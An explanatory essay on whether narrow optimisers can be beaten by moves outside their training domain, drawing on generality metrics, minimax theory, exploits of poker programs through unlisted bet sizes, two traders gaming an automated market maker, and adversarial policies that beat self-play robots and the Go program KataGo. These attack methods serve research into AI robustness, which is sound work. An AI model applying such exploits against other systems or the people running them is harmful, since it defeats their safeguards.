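# Can a narrow optimiser be beaten by moves outside its training domain?

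## What counts as narrow, general and outside the training domain

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. The best engines beat every human player, but none of them can stop a person from unplugging the computer. Anyone predicting how a contest with such a program will end has to consider both its skill at chess and the actions that chess doesn't include.

Unplugging a program's computer is easy to classify as a move outside its training domain. But the rules of a game also allow many moves that the program has rarely met in training, and it is hard to tell beforehand whether those moves are dangerous to it or merely bad. It is also unclear what decides a contest between opponents of about equal intelligence. Broader competence might decide it, or the side with more pieces, computing power or soldiers might win.

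### Optimisers, narrow and general

An optimiser is a system, conscious or not, that selects actions for how well they score on some goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to measure optimisation. His measure is the negative base-two logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in preference as the one the system achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes, which scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about 20 bits.

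A chess engine scores very high on this count when the outcomes are chess positions, but the count doesn't measure what else the engine can do. Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), published a day later, addresses this by defining intelligence as optimisation that uses resources efficiently and works across many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human who watches both can learn to do either. Yudkowsky groups the chess computer Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, according to IBM's history *Deep Blue*.

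A narrow system is highly competent in one domain and incompetent, or unable to act at all, elsewhere. Generality is the range of domains in which an agent is competent, not its skill in any one of them.

The frugality clause is the weaker part of the definition. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources spent. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this makes little sense, because "resources" are many different things with no common unit. He preferred a production function, which describes how output on a task changes as each input changes. That seems right for judging contests, where it matters which input would help more. A single ratio doesn't show whether a chess program would gain more from another hour of computation or from another rook.

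Generality has at least one formal measure that keeps it apart from skill. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start by giving every task a difficulty *h*. They then plot ψ(*h*), the share of tasks at that difficulty which an agent gets right. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality measures how closely the curve resembles a single step down:

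$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

Here Ψ is capability, *S* is spread, and Γ is generality. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond it. Its capability is 4, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A second agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 8, because it can handle only half of the subject matter. Its capability is also 4, but its spread is 4 and its generality is only 0.25. The second agent is the specialist, because it solves some very hard problems but fails some trivial ones.

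Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared humans and programs on predicting the next letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored high on capability and lower than most humans on generality. They solved difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed easy series of other kinds. However, on a different benchmark, simple reinforcement learners (programs that learn from reward) scored higher than humans on generality.

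In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that any such number can rank minds. They reject the picture of a single line that runs from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They argue that there are enormously many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so one scheme will give a system a general intelligence of 3.56 and an equally plausible scheme will give it a very different score. Humans look general only because the tests favour tasks that humans care about, and almost all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

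The 2021 measure is open to this criticism, as its own results show. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues graded 419 programs at classifying iris flowers and tried two definitions of difficulty. The most general program was a type of decision tree under one definition and a support vector machine under the other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument applies to close comparisons of narrowness and to overall totals. We can still say that one contestant can act in a particular domain where the other cannot, which is usually enough to predict who wins a contest.

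### Unfamiliar moves and outside actions

A system's training domain is the set of situations and actions that it was trained on or that its model of the task represents. An action beyond this domain can be either an unfamiliar move, which the rules of the game allow, or an outside action, which is not part of the game.

A clear example of an unfamiliar move comes from Go, the board game in which two players surround territory with stones. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play (playing against copies of itself). They then trained a second program to beat it. The attacker won almost every game by not passing until the board was nearly full. Both sides then passed, which ended the game, and the automatic count gave the attacker the win. AlphaZero's network had predicted victory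 with complete confidence until the end. The researchers' best guess is that the network had seen boards like these only at the very start of its self-play, when its games were close to random, and had since lost whatever it learned from them.

The weakness lay partly in the scoring convention that most computer Go uses, since human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero. The attack also took a lot of computation, with the experiments running for a day on 68 of Google's specialised chips, and the attacker could use its victim's move probabilities while it searched.

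Yudkowsky gives the standard example of an outside action. If Kasparov had been free to use any means against Deep Blue, he could have kicked the computer off the table, which takes far less ingenuity than a good chess move. The kick works because it starts a chain of causes that Deep Blue could neither model nor resist. Yudkowsky's other example is a tiger, which will follow a person who runs and wait below a person who climbs a tree, but has no defence against poisoned meat.

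A commenter, Adam Ierymenko, replied that humans swallow poisoned meat too, and gave opaque mortgage-backed securities as an example. Yudkowsky answered that a bad security attacks humans on their own level, because they can work out what is happening and fight back, which the tiger cannot do. The distinction is useful, but it makes "outside" a matter of degree, and a person who could have understood the trick but didn't still loses.

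The Kasparov example also leaves out Deep Blue's engineers, who could have put the machine back on the table and called security. Kasparov's kick beats the program, but not necessarily IBM.

### Why no legal surprise beats an equilibrium strategy

For one class of games, mathematics settles how much harm an unfamiliar move can do. The class is that of two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Write *V*₁(*x*, *y*) for the average winnings of player 1 when player 1 uses strategy *x* and player 2 uses strategy *y*. Either strategy may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in any finite game of this kind

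$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,V_1(x,y)\;=\;\min_{y}\,\max_{x}\,V_1(x,y)$$

On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy first, and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player with the right strategy could announce it in advance without doing worse. This shared quantity is the value of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it is an equilibrium strategy.

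Surprise has nothing to work with here, because the minimum on the left already runs over every legal strategy, including those that nobody has ever tried. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a single learning method for several kinds of game, calls this property perfect defence. The same paper gives the usual formula for how far a pair of strategies falls short of it. With *V*₂ for the average winnings of player 2, it reads

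$$\text{exploitability}(x,y)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_{x'}V_1(x',y)+\max_{y'}V_2(x,y')\Big)$$

Each term is the amount won by a best response, the opponent that wins the most against the strategy in the other seat. Averaging over the two seats cancels any advantage of moving first. The average is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against a player who throws each of the three with probability one third, rock wins, loses and ties equally often, so it averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero, and so does any plan that mixes the three throws over time. If the player instead throws rock half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. If both players use this rock-heavy mixture, its exploitability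 is 0.25.

This protection limits how much a player can win from weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues point out that the even mixture only ties on average with an opponent who always throws rock, even though that opponent is very easy to beat. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker used in research, they found that a near-equilibrium program won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak opponent.

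The theorem also has limits, which matter more outside games. Its guarantee loses much of its meaning with three or more players, and most real conflicts are not zero-sum. The guarantee also covers only the actions included in the model of the game. If the rules of rock-paper-scissors allowed a fourth gesture and a program had computed its mixture without it, the program's strategy would be perfect for the three-gesture game but would have no guarantee against an opponent who could use the fourth.

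### Games with no weakness worth exploiting

People have found the equilibrium strategy for some games. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can learn never to lose, even when the opponent picks unusual squares.

Checkers took longer to solve, with a computation that began in 1989 and ran almost continuously for most of two decades. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and gave an explicit strategy that never loses from the opening position with either colour. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to tabulate the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the table.

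A program can be far better than any living opponent and still lose to some sequence of moves that no living opponent knows. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that their program Chinook was much stronger than every human by 1996, but the proof that a program need never lose came eleven years later.

Poker adds hidden cards and chance. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe their 2015 solution of the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They call the game "essentially" solved, and they give the word an exact sense. Imagine an opponent who knows the program's ideal counter-strategy and plays it without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, the big blind being the game's unit of stakes. An average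 over 61 million hands therefore still wobbles enough that an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per hand cannot be told from zero with 95% confidence:

$$1.64\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx 0.001$$

*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) reports that the program's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, just under that threshold. The program plays only one form of poker, but this narrowness alone does not create a weakness that opponents can exploit within the rules, since even a genius playing for a lifetime could not be sure of beating it by legal means.

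### What self-play and search leave uncovered

The poker solution came from a form of self-play in which two copies of the program play each other repeatedly. At every decision point, each copy keeps a tally of regret, which measures how much better the other available actions would have done. It then shifts towards the actions with the most regret. In the basic version of the method, the near-equilibrium strategy is the average over all the rounds, and the last round's strategy may be very different. Rock-paper-scissors again shows why. Two copies that always answer the previous throw will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each copy is completely predictable at any moment, but its average over the cycle is the optimal mixture of one-third each. The hold'em team used a faster variant, CFR+, in which the copies' latest strategies settled close to equilibrium, so the team could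 skip the averaging.

This works when the program can keep a record for every decision point. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, and Bowling and colleagues needed heavy compression to fit the records into 11 terabytes. Timbers and colleagues put the number at around 10¹⁶⁰ for poker with free bet sizes and around 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, which is too many for any table. Programs for such games instead use a neural network, which learns from a sample of positions and estimates the rest. The sample comes from games the program plays against copies of itself, so it includes very few of the positions that those copies never steer towards, but the equilibrium guarantee requires every position to be covered.

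Learning from play can produce a highly exploitable player, even in a tiny game. Timbers and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on Leduc poker and found that a worst-case opponent could win slightly more from it than from a random player.

Tree search partly compensates for this. The program looks ahead through its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each position it examines is called a node or a visit. With *b* moves available in each position, looking *d* moves ahead produces about *b*ᵈ positions. The classic method, alpha-beta search, skips lines of play that provably cannot change the choice of move, and at best examines only the square root of that number. With ten moves available and six moves of lookahead, that means a thousand positions instead of a million. In a long game, the search still stops well before the end, so the program must estimate who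 is winning in the positions where it stops.

Newer programs of the AlphaZero type also use the network to choose which moves the search visits, so one bad estimate can keep the search from correcting another. In the Go experiment, the network gave passing a very low probability, and the search rarely visited it until the end of the game, when the network rated it a certain win. In one instance the researchers examined, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win. The program passed anyway because the search had already visited that move so many times.

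Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for games of this size, and for chess or Go it would be a crude measure anyway. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since an ideal opponent beats both every time. The two programs differ in how hard the winning line is to find. Training an attacker gives a rough estimate that can understate a program's weakness but not overstate it, because a successful attack proves a weakness exists, while a failed one may just have been a poor attack.

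### Skill, generality and resources

The everyday measure of skill is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, player A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent the exponent is −0.5, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over 100 games that player should collect about 76 points.

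The formula assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results, and this assumption can fail completely. Suppose three players always throw rock, paper and scissors respectively. In a round-robin tournament, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three earn the same rating. The formula then predicts an even score between any two of them, but one wins every game. Ratings can mislead in the same way about an attacker trained against a single opponent. It may lose to club players and still beat a program rated far above them, as happened to the strongest Go programs.

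Every contest therefore has three variables to track separately: skill, generality and resources. Skill is how well each side plays the game itself, as measured by ratings or exploitability. Generality is the range of domains in which each side can act competently, including those outside the game. Resources are what each side has apart from skill, such as material, numbers, time or computing power. The three are easy to confuse because having more of one often increases another. Deep Blue's computing power, for example, let it examine hundreds of millions of moves per second, which showed up as skill on the chessboard. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay asserts, without testing it, that the wealthier of two equally intelligent sides will usually win. Testing this requires contests in which skill and generality are nearly equal and only the resources differ.

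## Poker and trading programs that misjudged the size of a move

An equilibrium strategy protects a player only against the actions in the model used to compute it. In no-limit poker, players may bet any amount they hold, but for years the best programs modelled only a handful of bet sizes, so an opponent could legally make a bet that was unfamiliar to the program. A stock-trading program of the same period had a related fault. It reacted as strongly to a purchase of a few shares as to a purchase of thousands.

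### Why poker programs used a reduced game

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. In the limit form, which researchers solved in 2015, a player has at most three options because the rules fix the size of every raise. In the no-limit form played against professionals, the first raise can be any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000, so the game has too many decision points to list in a table.

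*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes the approach used by the leading programs, including Claudico, which Ganzfried and two others built at Carnegie Mellon University. The team first wrote a smaller game, called an abstraction, that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. These were set as fractions of the pot (the chips already staked), from a tenth of the pot up to all-in (everything the player has left). A supercomputer then spent several months computing a near-equilibrium for this smaller game. During a match, Claudico found the situation in the smaller game that best matched the real one and played the strategy stored for it.

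Leaving out most bet sizes does little harm when the program chooses its own bets, since it can keep to the sizes it has a strategy for, but its opponent can still bet the sizes that were left out.

### Translating an unlisted bet

The obvious way to handle a bet that isn't in a program's model is to treat it as one that is, which poker researchers call action translation. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives the example of an auction program that has a bid of $100 in its model and treats a bid of $101 as the same. An error of one dollar hardly matters, but errors grow when the model includes fewer bids. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) mentions a bid of $150 treated as $200.

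Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron pointed out in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (2009) that rounding to the nearest listed bet makes a player extremely exploitable. A bluff of *x* times the pot risks *x* to win 1, so it breaks even if the other player calls 1/(1 + *x*) of the time. The right calling rate is therefore 67% against a half-pot bet, 57% against three quarters of the pot and 50% against a full-pot bet. Suppose a program lists only the half-pot and full-pot bets and switches between them at 0.75. An opponent can bet 0.74 of the pot with a strong hand, which the program will treat as a half-pot bet and call too often, or 0.76 with a weak hand, which it will treat as a full-pot bet and fold to too often.

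Choosing between the two listed bets at random removes this sharp boundary. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), proposed a rule for the odds, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let *x* be the opponent's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let *A* and *B* be the nearest listed sizes below and above it. The program treats the bet as *A* with probability

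$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and otherwise as *B*. In Ganzfried's own example, the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so *x* is 0.2, and the nearest listed actions are a check (a bet of zero) and a bet of a quarter of the pot. The formula gives 1/6, so one time in six the program responds as if the opponent had not bet at all.

The formula keeps the average of 1/(1 + bet), the break-even calling rate, unchanged. Suppose a player bets 700 into a pot of 1,000, and the listed sizes are half the pot and the full pot. Then *f*(0.7) = (0.3 × 1.5)/(0.5 × 1.7), or about 0.53. The program calls at the 67% rate about 53% of the time and at the 50% rate the rest of the time, which averages 59%. This equals 1/1.7, the correct rate for the actual bet.

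The mapping doesn't correct the size of the pot afterwards. If the program calls the bet of 700, the real pot is 2,400, but the pot in its model is 2,000 if it treated the bet as half the pot, or 3,000 if it treated it as the full pot. If the opponent bets 0.7 of the pot in three rounds running, and the program rounds down and calls each time, the real pot grows from 1,000 to 2,400, then 5,760, then 13,824, while the pot in the model grows only to 8,000. The chance of rounding down all three times is about 15%, and when that happens, the program plays on with a strategy for a pot little more than half the real size.

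Claudico lost some large pots to errors like this in its match against four leading professionals in April and May 2015. In one hand it held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before any shared cards appeared. It had translated an earlier raise to a smaller size, so its model recorded only about 7,000, and it folded. Ganzfried notes that a 25% chance of winning would have justified a call, and that the hand had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. A player with 10,000 already in adds 10,000 more to contest a final pot of 40,000, so a 25% chance is enough. If the model records only 7,000, calling appears to take 13,000 more and require a 32.5% chance.

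In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. The mapping turned this raise into a call, which had only about a 3% chance of happening. Claudico later folded a fairly strong hand after committing about three quarters of its stack.

Ganzfried calls this the "off-tree problem" and doubts that a better mapping or a different list could remove it, because memory limits how many bet sizes the list can hold and some gaps between them will always be wide. Ganzfried and Sandholm also found cases in which a program improved when its designers added poor bets to the model and removed the best ones. One likely reason is that the program also uses the list to interpret its opponent's bets.

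The professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. Ganzfried doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from translation.

### What a simple attacker could win

A match between a poker program and people shows who won, but a better opponent might have won far more from the program. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method that needs little computation to find a minimum for how much more.

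Their attacker can query the program's strategy to find how often the program would make each bet with each possible hand. The attacker starts by giving equal weight to every hand the program might hold, out of the 1,326 two-card combinations. After each action, it multiplies each hand's weight by the probability that the program would have acted that way with that hand. If the program seldom raises with weak cards, a raise shifts the weight towards strong ones.

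The attacker then looks just one action ahead and assumes that neither side will bet again. Write *P* for the pot, *c* for the cost of calling, and *w* for the attacker's chance of holding the better hand at the end. For a possible bet *a*, let *F* be the chance that the program folds and *w*′ the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The expected gains, counting a fold as zero, are

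$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

$$U(a)=FP+(1-F)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 1,000, there is nothing to call and the attacker wins 60% of the time. Checking is worth 600. If the attacker bets 1,000, the program folds 40% of the time, but it calls with stronger hands, against which the attacker wins only 45% of the time. The bet is worth 400 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 2,000 − 0.55 × 1,000), or 610, so the attacker bets.

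This is crude poker, but every move is legal, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and two versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program. They also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table below shows the attacker's average winnings in big blinds per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker could bet only in the final two rounds.

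| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Pot-sized and all-in bets allowed | 56 bet sizes allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Full-card program | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand immediately loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. All four competition programs lost more than four times that much to this attacker. The top three programs of 2016 had differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches with one another, so the competition did not reveal the weakness.

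Most of these losses, however, occurred with ordinary bet sizes. The competition programs' models almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, and those bets alone were enough to win between 2.6 and 4 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling blame the programs for treating similar hands as identical. Adding bets that the models left out increased the winnings slightly against the 2013 Hyperborean and not at all against the 2014 version.

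The full-card program isolates the effect of bet size, because it made no errors about cards. A perfect attacker using only the listed bets could win just 0.09 big blinds per hand, and the simple attacker lost. With 56 sizes available, the simple attacker won 2.40 per hand. It still won 1.85 when limited to the listed bets plus the minimum bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. When the program interpreted an unlisted bet by choosing at random between the nearest listed sizes, its loss fell from 2.40 to about 1.98, which is still far worse than folding every hand.

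In the same experiment, when Lisý and Bowling let the attacker use all 56 bets from the first round onward, its winnings against the 2013 Hyperborean fell from 5.06 to 0.62. It bet large amounts too early, before it had learned much about the program's cards.

### Solving the game again for the bet actually made

Brown and Sandholm's solution, which they call nested subgame solving, was to stop translating unlisted bets. When an opponent makes one, the program builds a small new game that starts immediately after that bet, with the correct pot, and solves it during the hand. It does the same if the opponent makes another unlisted bet.

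Chess programs have always worked out their moves from the current position, but this is harder in poker because the cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm show the difficulty with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a fair coin landed and may either sell it or play on. Selling is worth $0.50 on heads and −$0.50 on tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses $1 on a correct guess and wins $1 on a wrong one. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, which makes playing on worth as much as selling whichever way the coin landed, and the game worth zero overall. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The swap reverses player 2's best strategy even though it changes only the value of an option that player 1 didn't take.

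The right response to a poker bet likewise depends on what the opponent could have earned by playing the same cards differently. The program estimates those earnings from its original solution to the reduced game. It then computes a new solution meant to leave the opponent no better off with the unlisted bet than with a listed one. If the estimates are poor, the response can still be exploitable, so this is weaker than an equilibrium guarantee.

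Brown and Sandholm measured the gain from nested solving in a shortened form of hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They removed the 0.75 bet from one player's model and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win by using it. This exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand with the pseudo-harmonic mapping and 0.119, about a twelfth as much, with the best version of nested solving. The player still had no precomputed strategy for the missing bet, so the whole gain came from working out a response after the bet was made.

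Their program Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker, and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. Less than two years earlier, Claudico had lost by about 0.09 big blinds per hand. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new treatment of unlisted bets, because Libratus also stopped merging similar hands in the later rounds and used an improved method for computing its basic strategy.

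Libratus still relied on its precomputed strategy in the first two rounds because the remaining game was too large to solve. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a way to stop the calculation partway through the game, so that a program can respond to the exact bet even in the early rounds.

### Agents that lose actions they trained with

A model can also be wrong by including actions that are no longer available. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained agents by self-play and then let an attacker delete some of their legal actions at chosen points in the game, always leaving at least one. The attacker learned by trial and error which deletions hurt the agents most.

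In Leduc poker, a tiny game used in research, a neural-network agent lost about 0.10 chips per hand before the attack. Random deletions raised the loss to 1.17, and deletions chosen by the attacker raised it to 2.57. In an enlarged version with 40 cards and 5,531 decision points, the corresponding losses were 0.09, 0.63 and 3.00. The attacker's deletions thus led to 2.2 times the loss from random ones in the small game and 4.8 times in the large one. In a separate test with a simpler learner, Kujur limited random deletion to about 65 decision points, the same number the attacker used, and the attacker still did 2.2 times as much damage.

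A further test suggests that the agent lost mainly because it had fewer options, not because the situation was unfamiliar. When Kujur trained an agent normally and imposed the deletions only afterwards, the agent lost 0.58 per hand. With continued training under the deletions the loss rose to 2.65, and an agent trained under them from scratch lost 2.71. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, this training should have reduced the loss. But the opponent, which kept all its options, also learned from the extra games.

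The attacker could also delete an opponent's legal moves, an action outside the game that no poker player can take. Kujur compares this to a robot's motor breaking or a software service being switched off. All the games were small, with at most five actions to choose from, so the size of the effect in full-scale poker is unknown.

### How two day traders moved Timber Hill's prices

Timber Hill was a market maker owned by the American broker Interactive Brokers. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day, charges slightly more than it pays, and earns the difference. An automated program set Timber Hill's prices on the Oslo stock exchange. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, each noticed a flaw in the program.

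According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), Timber Hill's program raised both its buying and selling prices after any purchase from it, however few shares were involved and even if the purchase took only part of the quantity on offer. Raising prices normally protects a market maker against buyers who may know something it doesn't. A large purchase is stronger evidence of such knowledge than a small one, but the program responded to both in the same way.

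The traders first bought a relatively large block at the undisturbed price, then pushed the program's prices up with a series of small purchases, and finally sold everything back at the higher price. As a simplified example of how this made money, suppose the program starts by buying at 99 kroner and selling at 101, and moves both prices by one krone after every trade.

| Trader's action | Shares | Price paid or received | Program then buys at / sells at |
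|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buys a large block | 1,000 | 101 | 100 / 102 |
| Buys five small lots in turn | 5 × 10 | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 | 105 / 107 |
| Sells three large lots in turn | 3 × 350 | 105, 104, 103 | 102 / 104 |

The trader pays 101,000 kroner for the block and 5,200 for the small lots, a total of 106,200. The three sales bring in 109,200, for a profit of 3,000 before brokerage fees. Without the small purchases, the trader would have had to sell the block in three lots at about 100, 99 and 98, at a loss of about 2,000. The method worked because the price moved with the number of trades, regardless of how many shares were traded. Many small purchases pushed it up, and a few large sales brought it only part of the way down. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling a block first and buying it back after small sales had lowered the price.

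The traders had to use shares that few other people traded, or someone else's order would have disturbed the sequence. The three shares in the case were Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, and the traders usually had to finish within a few minutes. They sometimes lost money, but over the whole period Veiby made a gross profit of 243,000 kroner in 42 instances and Larsen made 156,442 in 30. The court's text omits their names, but the shipping newspaper TradeWinds links each man to his sentence.

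The exchange's monitoring system raised alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in Odfjell. Kjøde (2010) reports in the presentation *Robotsaken* ("the robot case") that the exchange examined well over 100 instances.

### The conviction and the acquittal

In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and confiscated 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

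All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the law. The small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand, because they were meant to move the price, and the resulting prices were artificial. The majority acquitted the men under an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. Expert witnesses had testified that the market generally accepted such trading. The men had also acted openly and on a small scale, and their trades had little potential to harm the wider market. According to the English summary by the Supreme Court of Norway (2012), the majority saw the trades as a response to a market inefficiency, not as real manipulation.

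The leading judge for the majority reached this conclusion with some doubt. The dissenting judges saw no legitimate reason for the trades, since the traders' only purpose was to profit from a price they had distorted. In the dissenters' view, someone who had found such a fault should have told the regulator.

### What the exploiters needed

Neither man needed to understand how the trading program worked. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported. The two were strangers and found the same method within weeks of each other, which suggests that it was not very hard to find. They also did not need as much money as Timber Hill. They needed enough to buy the first block, and the market had to be quiet enough for their small orders to set the price.

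Lisý and Bowling's attacker needed even less breadth. It is a short procedure that plays only poker and looks one action ahead. It lost to the full-card program when limited to listed bets and won heavily when allowed others, although its reasoning was the same both times. It did have an advantage over human players, because it could look up exactly how its opponent would act with every hand, while the professionals who played Claudico had to work from what they saw at the table.

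General intelligence mattered more in choosing where to probe. Lisý and Bowling decided to try bets outside the usual list, and Larsen and Veiby guessed from the pattern of prices that they were trading against a machine. Once someone has identified a likely weakness, repeated trials and simple arithmetic can be enough to exploit it, as long as the program keeps responding in the same way.

The dissenting opinion in Norway's Supreme Court makes this last condition explicit. A human trader who followed Timber Hill's rule would soon have noticed the steady losses and stopped. The program could not detect them, so the method worked for months, until people intervened. The two men's combined gross profit was just under 400,000 kroner. Timber Hill eventually stopped adjusting its prices this way. The majority pointed out, however, that a firm may reasonably choose a program with a known imperfection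 if a better one would cost more than the losses it prevents.

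## How simple play beat the strongest Go programs

Timber Hill's pricing program followed a rule that two strangers could work out by trading against it. Programs that learn by self-play have also been exploited, first some that controlled simulated robots and then, more surprisingly, the best Go programs in the world. These programs were expected to be harder to exploit, because each copy trains by attacking the other's weaknesses.

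### Robots that lost to an opponent on the floor

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, experimented on simulated robots that an earlier team had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker, rewarding it only for beating the runner. The new blocker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner had.

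The new blocker dropped to the floor in a contorted position and never learned to stand. The runner fell over as well, although nothing had touched it. The blocker won 86% of its games this way, while an ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47%. Researchers call a player trained only to beat one particular opponent an adversarial policy.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to the blocker by feeding it a fixed, typical position for the blocker in place of the real one. The blinded runner beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time. Against the ordinary blocker, however, blinding the runner raised its losses from 47% to 78%. The fallen blocker hardly obstructed the runner, and had been winning because of what the runner saw.

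The runner could cope with opponents that were merely unfamiliar. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The runner failed only against a blocker trained to find a posture that disrupted it. Training the runner further against this fallen blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new blocker won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying on the floor and tripping the runner.

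These robots were clumsy to begin with, so the weakness might have come from low skill. To test that, some of the same researchers turned to Go, which programs had long played better than people.

### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Its creator, David Wu, modelled it on AlphaZero, with a neural network guiding a tree search. Training the 2022 version they attacked took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100 processor.

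During a game, the attackers could only place stones or pass. Unlike most opponents, though, they had a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give its network any position and read the output, but they could not inspect its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access.

The attacking program learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo rather than itself. It trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

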